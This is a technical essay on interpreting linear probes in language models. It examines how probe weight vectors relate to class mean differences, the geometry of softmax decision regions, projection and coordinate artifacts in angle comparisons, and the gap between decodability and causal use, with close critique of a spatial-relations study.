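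Tehenan and colleagues report a cosine of 0.97 for the relation "above" at layer 24 of their model, and describe it as near-perfect alignment. This is the cosine between the probe direction and the average activation of the first object in sentences where that object is above the second. It does not directly confirm that the weight vector is proportional to the mean difference, because they did not subtract the average for the other relations, and an average can point in a very different direction from a difference between averages. Tehenan and colleagues had also trained the probes on a different token.

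Tehenan and colleagues compared the two directions in a two-dimensional plane derived from the probes' weight vectors, which removes most of the ways two vectors can differ. A random direction in a plane has about an 8% chance of having a cosine of at least 0.97 with a given direction, compared with a chance of practically zero in 3,072 dimensions.

If the weight vector lies entirely in the plane, its cosine with the average activation in the full space is 0.97f, where f is the fraction of the average activation's length that lies in the plane. If f is a quarter, for example, the cosine is only 0.24.

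Another result in the same paper shows how much projection can change a cosine. Tehenan and colleagues tested whether relations combine by addition. They added the mean activations for two relations, such as "above" and "left", and compared the sum with the mean activation for "diagonally above and to the left". Across four such combinations, the average cosine was 0.40 in the original space and 0.99 after projection. The cosine of 0.97 could also be much lower in the original space.

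In theory, too, these probes need not be proportional to the mean difference. Tehenan and colleagues' formula is a least-squares fit without a bias, which can point in a different direction from the mean difference unless the activations are centered first.

### How fitting choices change the cosine

Standardizing the activations can create a large angle even in a simple case. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates that are uncorrelated within the classes. One coordinate has a standard deviation of 100, and the others have a standard deviation of 1. If the class means differ by the same number of standard deviations along every coordinate, the mean difference is proportional to (100, 1, …, 1).

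After standardization, every coordinate is equally useful, so the probe weights them equally. Converting back to the original coordinates divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, which gives (0.01, 1, …, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 1 in the standardized coordinates but 0.54 in the original ones, so a single coordinate creates an angle of 57 degrees. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardize to keep a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the probe. Said and colleagues also standardize before fitting. Even an extremely strong penalty wouldn't remove the angle in this example, because it pulls the weights toward the mean difference only in the standardized coordinates.

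More independent examples make both directions more reproducible, but the two don't necessarily converge. The number of activations can overstate the amount of independent data. In the study by Mehrafarin and Konstas, a typical training set for LLaMA had around 12,000 activations from only about 200 questions, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

With too few examples, even comparing how well the directions separate the classes can mislead. Braun projected activations onto the mean difference and onto the direction from linear discriminant analysis. For a dataset on which steering worked poorly, the classes overlapped heavily along the mean difference but were completely separate along the discriminant direction. Braun used the same activations to fit the directions and to compare them, with 500 per class in a space of 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's formula,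 a hyperplane could separate that many points in general position no matter how they were labeled, so the complete separation could reflect overfitting.

### What a fair test would report

A researcher could test the claim about spatial relations directly by computing both directions from activations at the same token, using all 3,072 dimensions. For "above", they would fit the probe, subtract the mean activation of sentences for the other five relations from the mean activation of "above" sentences, and take the cosine between this difference and the probe's weight vector. Reporting the cosine for all six relations at several layers would show whether a high value was typical.

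Anyone reporting the result would need to describe the loss, the penalty, how the bias was treated and any standardization, since each can change the angle. Giving the cosine in both the original and the standardized coordinates would show whether a few high-variance coordinates caused a low value. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels would provide a baseline.

The researcher should also fit both directions on two sets of sentences that share no nouns. If each direction is nearly the same in both sets but the cosine between the weight vector and the mean difference is low, the two directions really differ. If the weight vector changes greatly between the sets, noise could partly explain a low cosine, and the researcher would need more varied sentences to tell.

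## Does a probe direction point toward the region of its class?

Tehenan and colleagues conclude from their equation for the weight vector that each probe vector points toward the region its class occupies. Since the weight vector and the mean difference can be more than 70 degrees apart, this conclusion needs support of its own. It also needs a more exact meaning, because a direction has no starting point. "Points toward" could mean at least three things:

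- The score for the class rises as an activation moves along the weight vector w.
- The angle between w and the mean difference δ is less than 90 degrees.
- An activation from another class that moves along w arrives where the activations of this class lie.

Moving an activation x along a probe's weight vector w raises the probe's score because of how the score is defined. A step from x to x + tw changes w·x + b by t|w|², which is positive for any positive t. In the picture with three topics, a step of (3, 4) raises the cooking score by 25 from any starting point. A probe fitted to random labels also has a score that rises along its weight vector. If "region" means the half-space that the probe classifies as "cooking", any sentence's activation will reach it when moved far enough along w. But there may be no activations from cooking sentences near the point it reaches.

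### What a probe guarantees by beating a constant guess

A theorem from EleutherAI, an AI research group, guarantees under weak assumptions that the angle between w and δ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently that w·δ > 0. It applies to any linear predictor w·x + b whose average loss is lower than that of the best constant predictor, which gives every input the same score. The loss must be convex in the score and monotonic, meaning that a higher score never increases the loss for an example of the class and never reduces it for any other example. Logistic loss and the hinge loss that support vector machines use meet both conditions.

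The proof relies on a simple fact: w·δ is the average score of the class minus the average score of all other examples. The bias cancels out. Suppose this difference were zero or negative, and change the scores in two steps:

1. Give every example the average score of its own group. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the average loss (Jensen's inequality).
2. Give both groups the overall average score. The class's score rises or stays the same, and the score of the others falls or stays the same, so again the loss can't increase.

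Every example now has the same score, so the predictor is constant and can't have a lower loss than the best constant predictor. The original predictor's loss was at least as high, so it can't have beaten the best constant predictor either.

Squared error isn't monotonic, because it also penalizes an example of the class for a score above 1. The conclusion still holds for it. The average squared error is at least the variance of the score minus the label, which equals

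Var(score) + Var(label) − 2π(1 − π)w·δ,

where π is the share of examples in the class. The best constant has an error of Var(label), so a predictor can only do better if w·δ is positive.

A highly accurate probe can still have a negative product with the mean difference. Suppose a class has nine examples at 1 and one at −100 on a line, and ten other examples lie at −1. A probe with w = 1 and b = 0 classifies 19 of the 20 correctly. But the outlier pulls the class mean down to −9.1, so the mean difference is −8.1 and the probe points the opposite way. The theorem doesn't apply because the outlier's logistic loss is about 100, which makes the average loss far higher than a constant prediction's. If a probe makes no errors, the product must be positive, since every example of the class scores higher than every example outside it.

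EleutherAI also proves a converse, that any direction w with w·δ > 0 can be given a positive scale and a bias that make it a better predictor than the best constant. For logistic loss, this follows from adding a multiple c of w·x to the best constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 0 is −π(1 − π)w·δ, which is negative, so a small positive c reduces the loss.

The post states this converse for every convex monotonic loss, but its proof takes derivatives, and the converse can fail for the hinge loss, which is not differentiable everywhere. For a score s, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s) for examples in the class and max(0, 1 + s) for the others. Suppose 10% of examples belong to the class and lie at 1, while the others are split evenly between −1 and 1. The mean difference is positive, but giving every example a score of −1 yields an average loss of 0.2, and no choice of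 scale and bias yields a lower one.

A probe that beats a constant guess on a smooth loss such as the logistic is therefore guaranteed only to point less than 90 degrees away from the mean difference. Half of all directions do. In the earlier example with a mean difference of (10, 1) and variances of 100 and 1, the direction (−0.09, 1) is 89.4 degrees from the mean difference. It classifies 51.5% of examples correctly with the threshold halfway between the means, even though its first coordinate is negative and the mean difference's is positive.

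Much more accurate probes can also point almost 90 degrees away from the region of their class. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, show that a boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data barely vary and still classify almost all inputs the same way. In their example, the data are normally distributed around the boundary, with a variance of 1 along one direction and one millionth along another. Turning the weight vector from 9 degrees to 81 degrees away from the first direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of inputs.

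### Where a step along the weight vector ends

Starting from the mean of the other examples, a short enough step along the probe direction w moves closer to the class mean if w makes an acute angle with the line from the first mean to the second. A longer step may not end near the class.

In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the best weight vector w is (0.1, 1). If the class mean is at (10, 1), the mean of the other group is at (0, 0) and the bias is zero, the class mean has a score of 2. A point that starts at (0, 0) and moves along w reaches the same score at about (0.20, 1.98), where it is still 9.85 units from the class mean, compared with 10.05 at the start. Measured in standard deviations along each axis, the distance falls only from 1.41 to 1.39.

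Each coordinate contributes half of the class mean's score. The moving point's first coordinate hardly changes, so the point has to go almost twice as far along the second axis as the class mean to reach the same score. It comes closest to the class mean about halfway through the step, at a distance of 0.99 standard deviations, and then overshoots.

The score still rises because the point becomes much less typical of the group it came from. If both groups are normally distributed, that group's density at the point falls from 100% of its peak to 14% over the whole step, while the class's density rises only from 37% of its peak to 38%. Almost none of the rise in the score therefore comes from the point becoming more typical of the class.

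When the groups are better separated, the point can end up far from both. If the mean difference is (100, 10) and the spread stays the same, the same procedure ends at about (1.98, 19.8), which is 13.9 standard deviations from the class mean and 19.8 from the other group's mean. Neither group has appreciable density there, although the probe's confidence is the same as at the class mean. Stopping earlier doesn't help much, since the point never comes closer to the class mean than 9.9 standard deviations.

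For any linear probe with a positive w·δ, moving along w until the score matches that of the class mean takes a step of length |δ|cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. This leaves a distance of |δ|sin θ to the class mean, and no other point on the path is closer in Euclidean distance. The fraction of the original distance that remains therefore depends only on θ. At the example's angle of 78.6 degrees, 98% remains. The cosines of 0.16 to 0.43 implied for the LLaMA probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas would leave 90 to 99%, and the cosine of 0.5 for rhetorical questions on Reddit would leave 87%.

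Tanay and Griffin use the same geometry to study adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier give a different answer. They move an image along a linear classifier's weight vector until its score has the same size but the opposite sign. Applied to one class mean, this move reaches the other mean only for the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the nearer mean and therefore has the mean difference as its weight vector. For other boundaries that pass through the midpoint between the means, the angle θ measures how far the moved mean lands from the other mean.

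They also constructed a case in which moving along the probe direction carries every image of one class into the region of the other. Each image has random noise in its left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class. Its weights were close to zero on the left half and equal across the right half. Moving an image from the black class along this weight vector turns it into a member of the white class, because the classes differ only by a uniform shift in the right half.

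When a one-vs-rest probe pools several classes, adding its weight vector to the sentences of one pooled class can fail to move them onto the target class, even if the vector equals the mean difference. In the picture with three topics, the mean difference for cooking is (3, 4), and adding it moves the average of the other sentences to the cooking mean at (4, 5). But it moves the center of the sport sentences from (3, 0) to (6, 4) and the center of the law sentences from (−1, 2) to (2, 6). These new centers are on opposite sides of the cooking sentences, each 2.2 units from the cooking mean, while every cooking sentence is exactly 1 unit from it. Moving the sport sentences onto the cooking sentences requires the difference between those two class means, (1, 5).

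To test this directly for the spatial relations, a researcher could move activations of "below" sentences along the "above" vector until they scored like activations of real "above" sentences. The researcher could then compare the distance from the moved activations to the nearest real "above" activations with the usual distances among the real ones. The test would use held-out sentences and all 3,072 dimensions.

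### A class that lies between two others

A class can also occupy a clear region without having a direction of its own. Suppose the three classes on a line from the earlier example of tight clusters are equally common and lie at −1, 0 and 1. The mean difference δ for the middle class is zero, so w·δ is zero for every w. EleutherAI's theorem then implies that a one-vs-rest probe for this class can't beat a constant guess. Logistic regression and least squares both give a weight of zero.

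With the softmax scores −4x − 2, 0 and 4x − 2, the middle class has the highest score when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. This region is bounded on both sides, but the class's weight is still zero. A spatial axis could easily produce this arrangement. If a model placed "level with" halfway between "below" and "above" on a line, a probe could recognize all three relations even though the weight vector for "level with" was zero and so had no direction.

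Even the sign of a softmax weight can be arbitrary. Adding 5 to all three weights gives the scores x − 2, 5x and 9x − 2, which produce the same probabilities. The class at −1 now has a positive weight, so its score rises to the right, away from its examples. Its probability still falls in that direction because the other scores rise faster. A penalty on large weights removes this ambiguity by making the weights sum to zero.

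But moving an activation along a class's weight vector can take it out of that class's region. Suppose four classes lie on a line at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a softmax probe assigns each point to the nearest one. If the weights sum to zero, the class at 1 has a positive weight, so its weight vector points right. Moving an activation to the right takes it through this class's region, which runs from 0 to 2, and then into the region of the class at 3.

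Least squares has more trouble with a class in the middle. With one target per class and the three classes' examples exactly at −1, 0 and 1, the fitted scores are 1/3 − x/2, 1/3 and 1/3 + x/2. The middle class's score equals the others at x = 0 and is below one of them everywhere else. *Linear Methods for Classification*, a textbook chapter, calls this masking and gives a two-dimensional example where straight boundaries easily separate three classes but least squares misses the middle one completely. On a vowel recognition problem with eleven classes and ten dimensions, the chapter reports test errors of 67% for least squares and 56% for linear discriminant analysis, and suggests that masking contributed to the difference.

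On the line with three classes, the least-squares and softmax probes both have negative, zero and positive weights for the three classes. Least squares gives all three classes the same bias, so it never predicts the middle class. The softmax probe gives the outer classes a lower bias, so it does predict the middle class. A researcher who compared only the directions would miss this difference.

Tehenan and colleagues fitted their probes by least squares, but the probes' accuracy on six relations was 1.00, so no relation was masked. The example of classes on a line is more relevant to classes that form a scale, such as dates, sizes or degrees of agreement.

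### The shape of softmax regions

A softmax probe assigns an activation x to class i if no other class scores higher:

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other class j.

Each of these conditions describes a half-space, and the region of class i is their intersection. That region depends only on the differences between weight vectors and between biases, so wᵢ alone doesn't determine where it is.

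Such a region is always convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the expression above is zero or positive at both ends of the line, it is also zero or positive everywhere in between. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) note in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* that the regions for a softmax classifier's predicted labels are therefore convex in its last layer. Regions in earlier layers need not be convex, because the later layers are non-linear. To measure how convex they are, the researchers took pairs of activations that led to the same prediction, placed ten points along the line between each pair and ran each point through the remaining layers. They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, sound, text and other data.

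A convex region can contain separate groups of activations. Tětková and colleagues also tested convexity on a graph that joins each activation to its ten nearest neighbors. In a class that is convex on this graph, the shortest path between two members passes only through other members. A class made of two separate groups can fail this test even if both groups lie inside the same convex region.

Softmax regions also extend far beyond the data. In the two-dimensional picture, the softmax probe assigns the point (100, 100) to cooking, although the point is far from every sentence and 135 units from the cooking mean. The cooking score there exceeds the next-highest score by 584, compared with 13 at the cooking mean, so the probe is more confident at the distant point than at the mean.

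In a space with many more dimensions than there are classes, the region a probe assigns to each class is unbounded. A softmax probe for six relations has at most five linearly independent differences between weight vectors. In 3,072 dimensions, this leaves at least 3,067 directions, perpendicular to all of these differences, along which an activation can move any distance without changing the class the probe assigns. The region for "above" therefore extends far beyond the part of the space where activations of "above" sentences lie.

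Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues examined this difference in Llama-3.2-1B in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026). They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. They trained softmax probes to read the distribution's mean from the activations. The nine classes were means from 300 to 700, and the standard deviation was always 100. Accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last.

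The activations for the nine classes lay along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues point out that the arrangement of the probe vectors describes which directions matter for the boundaries between classes, not where these activations are. When they moved activations for a mean of 300 along the difference between the weight vectors for 700 and 300, the model's predictions no longer resembled normal distributions with a standard deviation of 100.

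Moving along the difference between the two class means also caused problems. This path ends at the mean for 700, but because it is straight, it cuts across the curve and can miss the classes in between. If three class means lay at (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (5, 0), the point halfway between the first and last would be 5 units from the middle one. In the experiment, when the predictions along the straight path averaged 500, they were spread much more widely than the real class for 500. A path that followed the curve through the class means kept the spread much closer to 100. These results come from number sequences, and classes without a natural order may not lie along a curve.

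## What do the angles between several probe directions show?

Researchers also compare the directions of several probes by measuring the angles between them. Tehenan and colleagues define a spatial world model partly by such angles. In their definition, the vectors for "left", "above" and "in front" are at right angles to each other, and the vector for "right" is the vector for "left" with its sign reversed. They look for this arrangement in their probes' weight vectors. But right angles and exactly opposite directions can also come from the fitting method, a projection or the choice of coordinates.

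### Weight vectors that must sum to zero

The least-squares formula gives each of K classes a weight vector wᵢ = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the 0-or-1 target for class i. Every example belongs to exactly one class, so the K targets always add up to 1. The covariance of anything with a constant is zero. If the probe has a bias, adding up the weight vectors therefore gives

w₁ + … + w_K = Σ⁻¹Cov(x, 1) = 0.

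The same holds for a softmax probe that starts with all weights at zero and learns by gradient descent. Each step changes wᵢ by a multiple of the average of (yᵢ − pᵢ)x, where yᵢ is the target for class i and pᵢ is the probability the probe gives to that class. The targets and the probabilities each sum to 1 across the classes, so the changes to the K vectors sum to zero. The optimizer Adam can break this constraint because it rescales every coordinate of every weight vector separately.

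If the K vectors all have length r, the squared length of their sum is Kr² plus r² times the sum of the cosines over all K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. Since the vectors sum to zero, this squared length is zero, so the average cosine is −1/(K − 1).

With two classes, the average cosine is −1, so the two weight vectors are exact opposites whether the classes are "above" and "below", cats and teapots, or random labels. With six classes, the average is −0.2, the value that every pair approaches under neural collapse. Three antipodal pairs at right angles to each other also average −0.2, because three of the fifteen cosines are −1 and the other twelve are 0. A negative average is therefore no evidence of opposites, and any such evidence has to come from differences between pairs.

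The same constraint applies to mean differences. When the classes are equally common, each difference is the class mean minus the overall mean, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every class, so the differences also sum to zero.

Softmax probes can give identical probabilities but have different angles between their weight vectors. The probe in the two-dimensional picture has the weight vectors (4, 5) for cooking and (3, 0) for sport, which are 51 degrees apart. Subtracting the average of the three topics' vectors from each one changes no probability, but the cooking and sport vectors become (2, 8/3) and (1, −7/3), which are 120 degrees apart.

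### How a projection creates opposites

The four vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) end at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each corner is 2.83 units from every other, and the cosine between any two vectors is −1/3, so no two point in opposite directions.

Dropping the third coordinate leaves (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are two antipodal pairs at right angles. The vectors in each pair shared only the third coordinate. Dropping the second coordinate instead would pair the vectors differently. If the corners stood for "above", "below", "left" and "right", one projection could make "above" the opposite of "below" and another could make it the opposite of "left".

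Any four vectors of equal length in a plane that sum to zero form two antipodal pairs, whether or not they come from a tetrahedron. Placed end to end, they form a rhombus, whose opposite sides are parallel. Projecting two different unit vectors a and b onto their difference also makes them exact opposites, whatever the angle between them. If the cosine of that angle is c, their dot products with a − b are 1 − c and −(1 − c).

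Principal component analysis (PCA) often keeps such differences, because it selects the directions along which the vectors vary most. For a and b, the spread along their difference is 1 − c and the spread along their sum is 1 + c. The spread along the difference is therefore larger if the cosine c is even slightly negative.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

Suppose we multiply every activation x by an invertible matrix M. A probe with weight vector w keeps all its scores if we replace w with M⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M times w, because

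(M⁻ᵀw)·(Mx) = w·x.

A mean difference δ is a difference between activations, so it becomes Mδ instead. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, stress that weight vectors and differences between activations are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of d numbers. Comparing them by angle requires choosing an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many possible choices.

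For example, the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10, the weight vectors that give the same scores are (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which are 169 degrees apart. If we multiply the second coordinate instead, they are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are only 11 degrees apart. The classes are equally separable in all three cases.

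Two exactly opposite probe directions stay opposite under any invertible linear change of coordinates M, because M⁻ᵀ(−w) = −M⁻ᵀw. But if two directions don't lie on the same line, some change of coordinates can give them any angle between 0 and 180 degrees. Whether they are at right angles or nearly opposite therefore depends on the coordinate system.

Some parts of a language model have no natural coordinate system. Attention layers compute "query" and "key" vectors and compare them by their dot products. Yao, Li and Liu point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change the model's output. It would change the angles between probes trained on queries, so those angles aren't a property of what the model computes. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, the running sum passed from layer to layer, where Tehenan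 and colleagues recorded their activations.

In one plot, they treat weight vectors as positions. For a pair such as "above" and "below", they draw the decision boundary halfway between the two projected weight vectors. If all activations doubled in size, the weight vectors would halve, so the boundary they drew would move toward the origin while the activations moved away from it, unless the boundary already passed through the origin.

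### An inner product based on meaning

The choice of coordinates is also open at a model's last layer. There, a language model gives each next token y the score λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the activation for the context x and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that replacing γ(y) with A(γ(y) − γ₀) and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), for any invertible matrix A and constant vector γ₀, leaves every next-token probability unchanged. The model's output therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product for measuring angles.

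Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the inner product according to meaning. They represent a concept such as gender by the average difference between the token vectors of word pairs like "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if either can change without the other, as a word's gender and its language can. Their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, defines a causal inner product as zero for the vectors of any two causally separable concepts. They estimate it from the covariance of the token vectors, which amounts to whitening them. Under this inner product, the vector for reading a concept is the same as the vector for changing it, which removes the mismatch between weight vectors and difference vectors.

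Lee and colleagues note that the theory covers only the last layer. A follow-up, *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), leaves intermediate layers to future research, so it doesn't provide an inner product for layers 8, 16 and 24 of the 28-layer model in the spatial study.

One objection to the evidence that separable concepts are orthogonal is that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so almost any two unrelated vectors would pass the test. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere", even where it shouldn't. The post makes the same criticism of later work, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which represents categories as polytopes, the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons.

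Whitening makes the problem worse. If we whiten N vectors in d dimensions and the results have similar lengths, the root-mean-square cosine between them is about √(1/d − 1/N), whatever their original arrangement. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, with 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.015. Near-zero cosines after whitening are therefore weak evidence about meaning. Finding clearly larger cosines between concepts that depend on each other than between random ones would be more informative.

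### Which spatial relations are opposites?

Tehenan and colleagues tabulate how well the vectors for three inverse pairs align, both in the full 3,072 dimensions and after projecting them with PCA:

| Inverse pair | Layer 8, full | Layer 8, projected | Layer 16, full | Layer 16, projected | Layer 24, full | Layer 24, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
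| Left / right | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| In front / behind | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

These numbers are almost certainly cosines between one vector in each pair and the negative of the other, although the table labels them as cosines between the two vectors and the paper never mentions the sign change. A cosine of 0.98 between "above" and "below" would mean that they point in almost the same direction, but the text gives the result as w_below ≈ −w_above, and the plots show the two vectors on opposite sides. The ordinary cosines at layer 24 would then be −0.45, −0.96 and −0.11, which correspond to angles of 117, 165 and 96 degrees.

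Only the vectors for "left" and "right" point in nearly opposite directions in the full space. Those for "above" and "below" are partly opposed, but only 20% of each vector's squared length lies along the other's line. For "in front" and "behind", the share is 1.3%, so these two vectors are nearly perpendicular.

The cosine of −0.11 between "in front" and "behind" is still about six standard deviations from what random directions would give, but this opposition may result from how the probes were fitted. If six weight vectors of equal length sum to zero, their fifteen cosines add up to −3. The three inverse pairs contribute −1.52, so the other twelve would average −0.12, and "in front" and "behind" would be no more opposed than two supposedly unrelated relations. The constraint may not hold for these probes, because Tehenan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each relation with Adam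 and stopped early. Checking it would require all fifteen cosines.

The projection accounts for much of the near-perfect opposition. If relations from different pairs are roughly perpendicular, the three directions of greatest spread among the weight vectors at layer 24 are the differences between the two vectors in each pair, with spreads of 1.96, 1.45 and 1.11. Projecting onto these differences makes the vectors in all three pairs look opposite. In the full space, only left and right are more opposed at layer 24 than at layer 8, although the paper concludes from the table that the spatial encoding improves in deeper layers.

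Results from another model, Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B, come close to the tetrahedron example. At layer 20, the full-space alignment is 0.20 for above and below and 0.17 for left and right. The two other pairs in that table, above with left and below with right, have cosines of 0.10 and 0.12. The four vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the distances between their tips range from about 1.3 to 1.6. Projecting them onto two dimensions raises the alignment to 1.00 for above and below and 0.98 for left and right.

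Tehenan and colleagues describe their spatial basis as compact because three principal components explain nearly all the variance in the probe directions. With only four relations, three components would explain all the variance whatever the model had learned, because four vectors span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted.

Even the strong result for left and right might have a non-spatial explanation. A one-vs-rest probe's weights depend mostly on what separates its class from the classes most easily confused with it. Suppose three equally common classes lie at (5, 1), (5, −1) and (−5, 0), with no spread. The least-squares weight vectors for the two neighboring classes are (0.05, 0.5) and (0.05, −0.5), with a cosine of −0.98. Their mean differences are (5, 1.5) and (5, −1.5), with a cosine of +0.83. The weight vectors are almost opposite because the two classes are close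 together and each probe is trained to separate one from the other.

The wording of the sentences could produce this arrangement. "To the left of" and "to the right of" differ in one word, while the other four relations are shorter and worded differently. "In front of" and "behind" share no words and differ in length, and are also the least opposed pair. Comparing the class means would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model represents left and right as opposites, their means should lie on opposite sides of the average for the other relations.

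### Sets of probes that trace a curve

The pattern of angles can be informative when classes have a natural order. Lee and colleagues list work that found circular representations of the days of the week in two language models. If the seven class means are equally spaced on a circle and each class is equally spread in all directions, the softmax weight vectors point outward at intervals of about 51 degrees. Their average cosine is −1/6, which the constraint requires for any seven weight vectors of equal length. But the individual cosines vary, and Monday's vector has a cosine of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. This pattern suggests a circle. Monday's and Thursday's vectors are nearly opposite because of where the days fall on the circle, not because the days have opposite meanings.

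Sarfati and colleagues compared the angles between probes for the nine distribution means in their number-sequence experiment. The cosine between two probe vectors changed smoothly with the difference between their means. They also approximated the vector for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the vectors for 300 and 400, without training a new probe. They call such a set of probes a linear field probe. Probes for unordered classes, such as cats, dogs and horses, would probably not show this continuity.

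A smooth set of probe vectors doesn't by itself show that the activations lie on a curve. Sarfati and colleagues used probes without a bias, and the weight vectors of such probes can trace a curve even when the activations lie on a straight line. For example, suppose the class means lie at (1, t), with a different t for each class. A softmax probe can then use the constant first coordinate as a bias, which gives weight vectors proportional to (−t²/2, t). These vectors trace a parabola. A curved surface can also produce parallel weight vectors. Sarfati and colleagues illustrate this with points on a helicoid, a surface shaped like a spiral ramp, using probes that divide it into slices along one axis.

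They also tested a probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 on pairs farther along the scale. It became less accurate, which they interpret as a sign of curvature. But accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction. Even if the activations lay on a straight line, a threshold between 300 and 350 would put both 400 and 450 on the same side, and accuracy would fall to 50%. Measuring whether the probe still ranks 450 above 400 would test the direction independently of the threshold. The stronger evidence for a curve is that the activations bend visibly in a PCA plot and that predictions became distorted when Sarfati and colleagues moved activations in a straight line.

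Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that linear probes can also recover coordinates from a curved surface. They passed points from a flat square through a fixed random transformation and then a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, linear probes could read both coordinates of the square almost perfectly, even if the network's weights were random and untrained.

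To detect the difference, they reversed the prediction and measured how much of the variance in the network's activations a linear function of the two coordinates explained. At a width of 1,024, it explained about 20% for the random network and 99% for a network trained to report the coordinates with a strong penalty on large weights. The random network had bent the square into a saddle, and the probes recovered the coordinates from two straight directions within it. For a network trained without the penalty, the figure was 78%, although the probes were equally accurate.

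The reversed measure is hard to score highly on because it also counts variation from sources other than the chosen coordinates. A low value can mean that the representation is curved or that the activations contain a lot of other information, as a language model's usually do. Kutluozen and colleagues tested six pretrained image networks and found more structure than in a random network, but much less than a flat map of the chosen factors would have.

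### Comparing probes between a model and its successor

The angle between probes from two different models is meaningful only if the models share a coordinate system. A model made by further training another one at least starts with the same coordinates. Tsatsos compared four base models with distilled versions, which were trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The average cosine between the weight vectors of the base model's probe and a new probe trained on the distilled model was between 0.67 and 0.77, or an angle of 39 to 48 degrees.

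Tsatsos treats these cosines as lower bounds on the agreement, because two regularized probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. He didn't measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ. For the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts, the cosines were 0.82 to 0.86 after he divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Without this scaling, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result, and the cosine for one model varied between 0.63 and 0.99 depending on which prompts he left out.

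The angle was also a poor predictor of how well a transferred probe performed. If both classes were round clouds of equal width and distillation only rotated the direction between them by an angle θ, a base model's probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the new model, which is 82 to 86% here. Tsatsos estimated that the probes kept 88 to 98%, possibly because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weight vector and so didn't affect its scores. He calls this pattern exploratory because it rests on four models.

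He also measured how far distillation rotated 38 other directions, computed the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Most rotated by similar amounts, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in all four models. The rotation of 30 to 35 degrees therefore doesn't indicate that distillation specifically changed how the models represent harmful requests.

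## Does the model use the boundary or direction that a probe finds?

Researchers fit a probe's hyperplane to the model's activations and to labels they supply, without using the model's output. The hyperplane therefore need not match any boundary where the output changes.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and a model answers "yes" whenever the second is above 1. The examples of a class lie close to (2, 2) and the other examples lie close to (0, 0). A probe with w = (1, 1) and b = −2 classifies every example correctly. Moving an activation from (0, 0) to (3, 0) raises its score from −2 to 1, so the probe assigns it to the class, but the model still answers "no". Moving it from (0, 0) to (0, 1.5) instead changes the model's answer to "yes", but the probe's score stays negative.

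In a language model's last layer, the boundary between two possible next tokens is a hyperplane, because the model scores each token with a dot product. In earlier layers, the boundary can curve and its position depends on the activations at other tokens, because attention and non-linear steps still lie between the activation and the output. The boundary also depends on what the model is asked. Changing an activation in a sentence about a cup and a table might change the answer to "Where is the cup?" but not the answer to "How many objects are there?"

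### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that research on the linear representation hypothesis often conflates. The first, representation formation, is that a feature becomes linearly decodable from the activations, which a probe can test. The second, representation use, is that the model's later computation relies on that representation to produce its output. Testing the second claim requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect.

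The linear representation hypothesis has a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, and a weak version, in which they represent some features this way. The circular representations of weekdays count against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute, because it allows for features that are not represented as directions.

Lee and colleagues propose testing claims about one feature at a time. Each claim must name the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset, and must state whether the model forms a representation of the feature or uses it. A claim that the model forms a representation requires a linear map that predicts the feature from the activations within a stated tolerance. A claim about use must also specify an intervention. The model uses the representation on that dataset if the intervention changes the output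 in the way that a change in the feature would.

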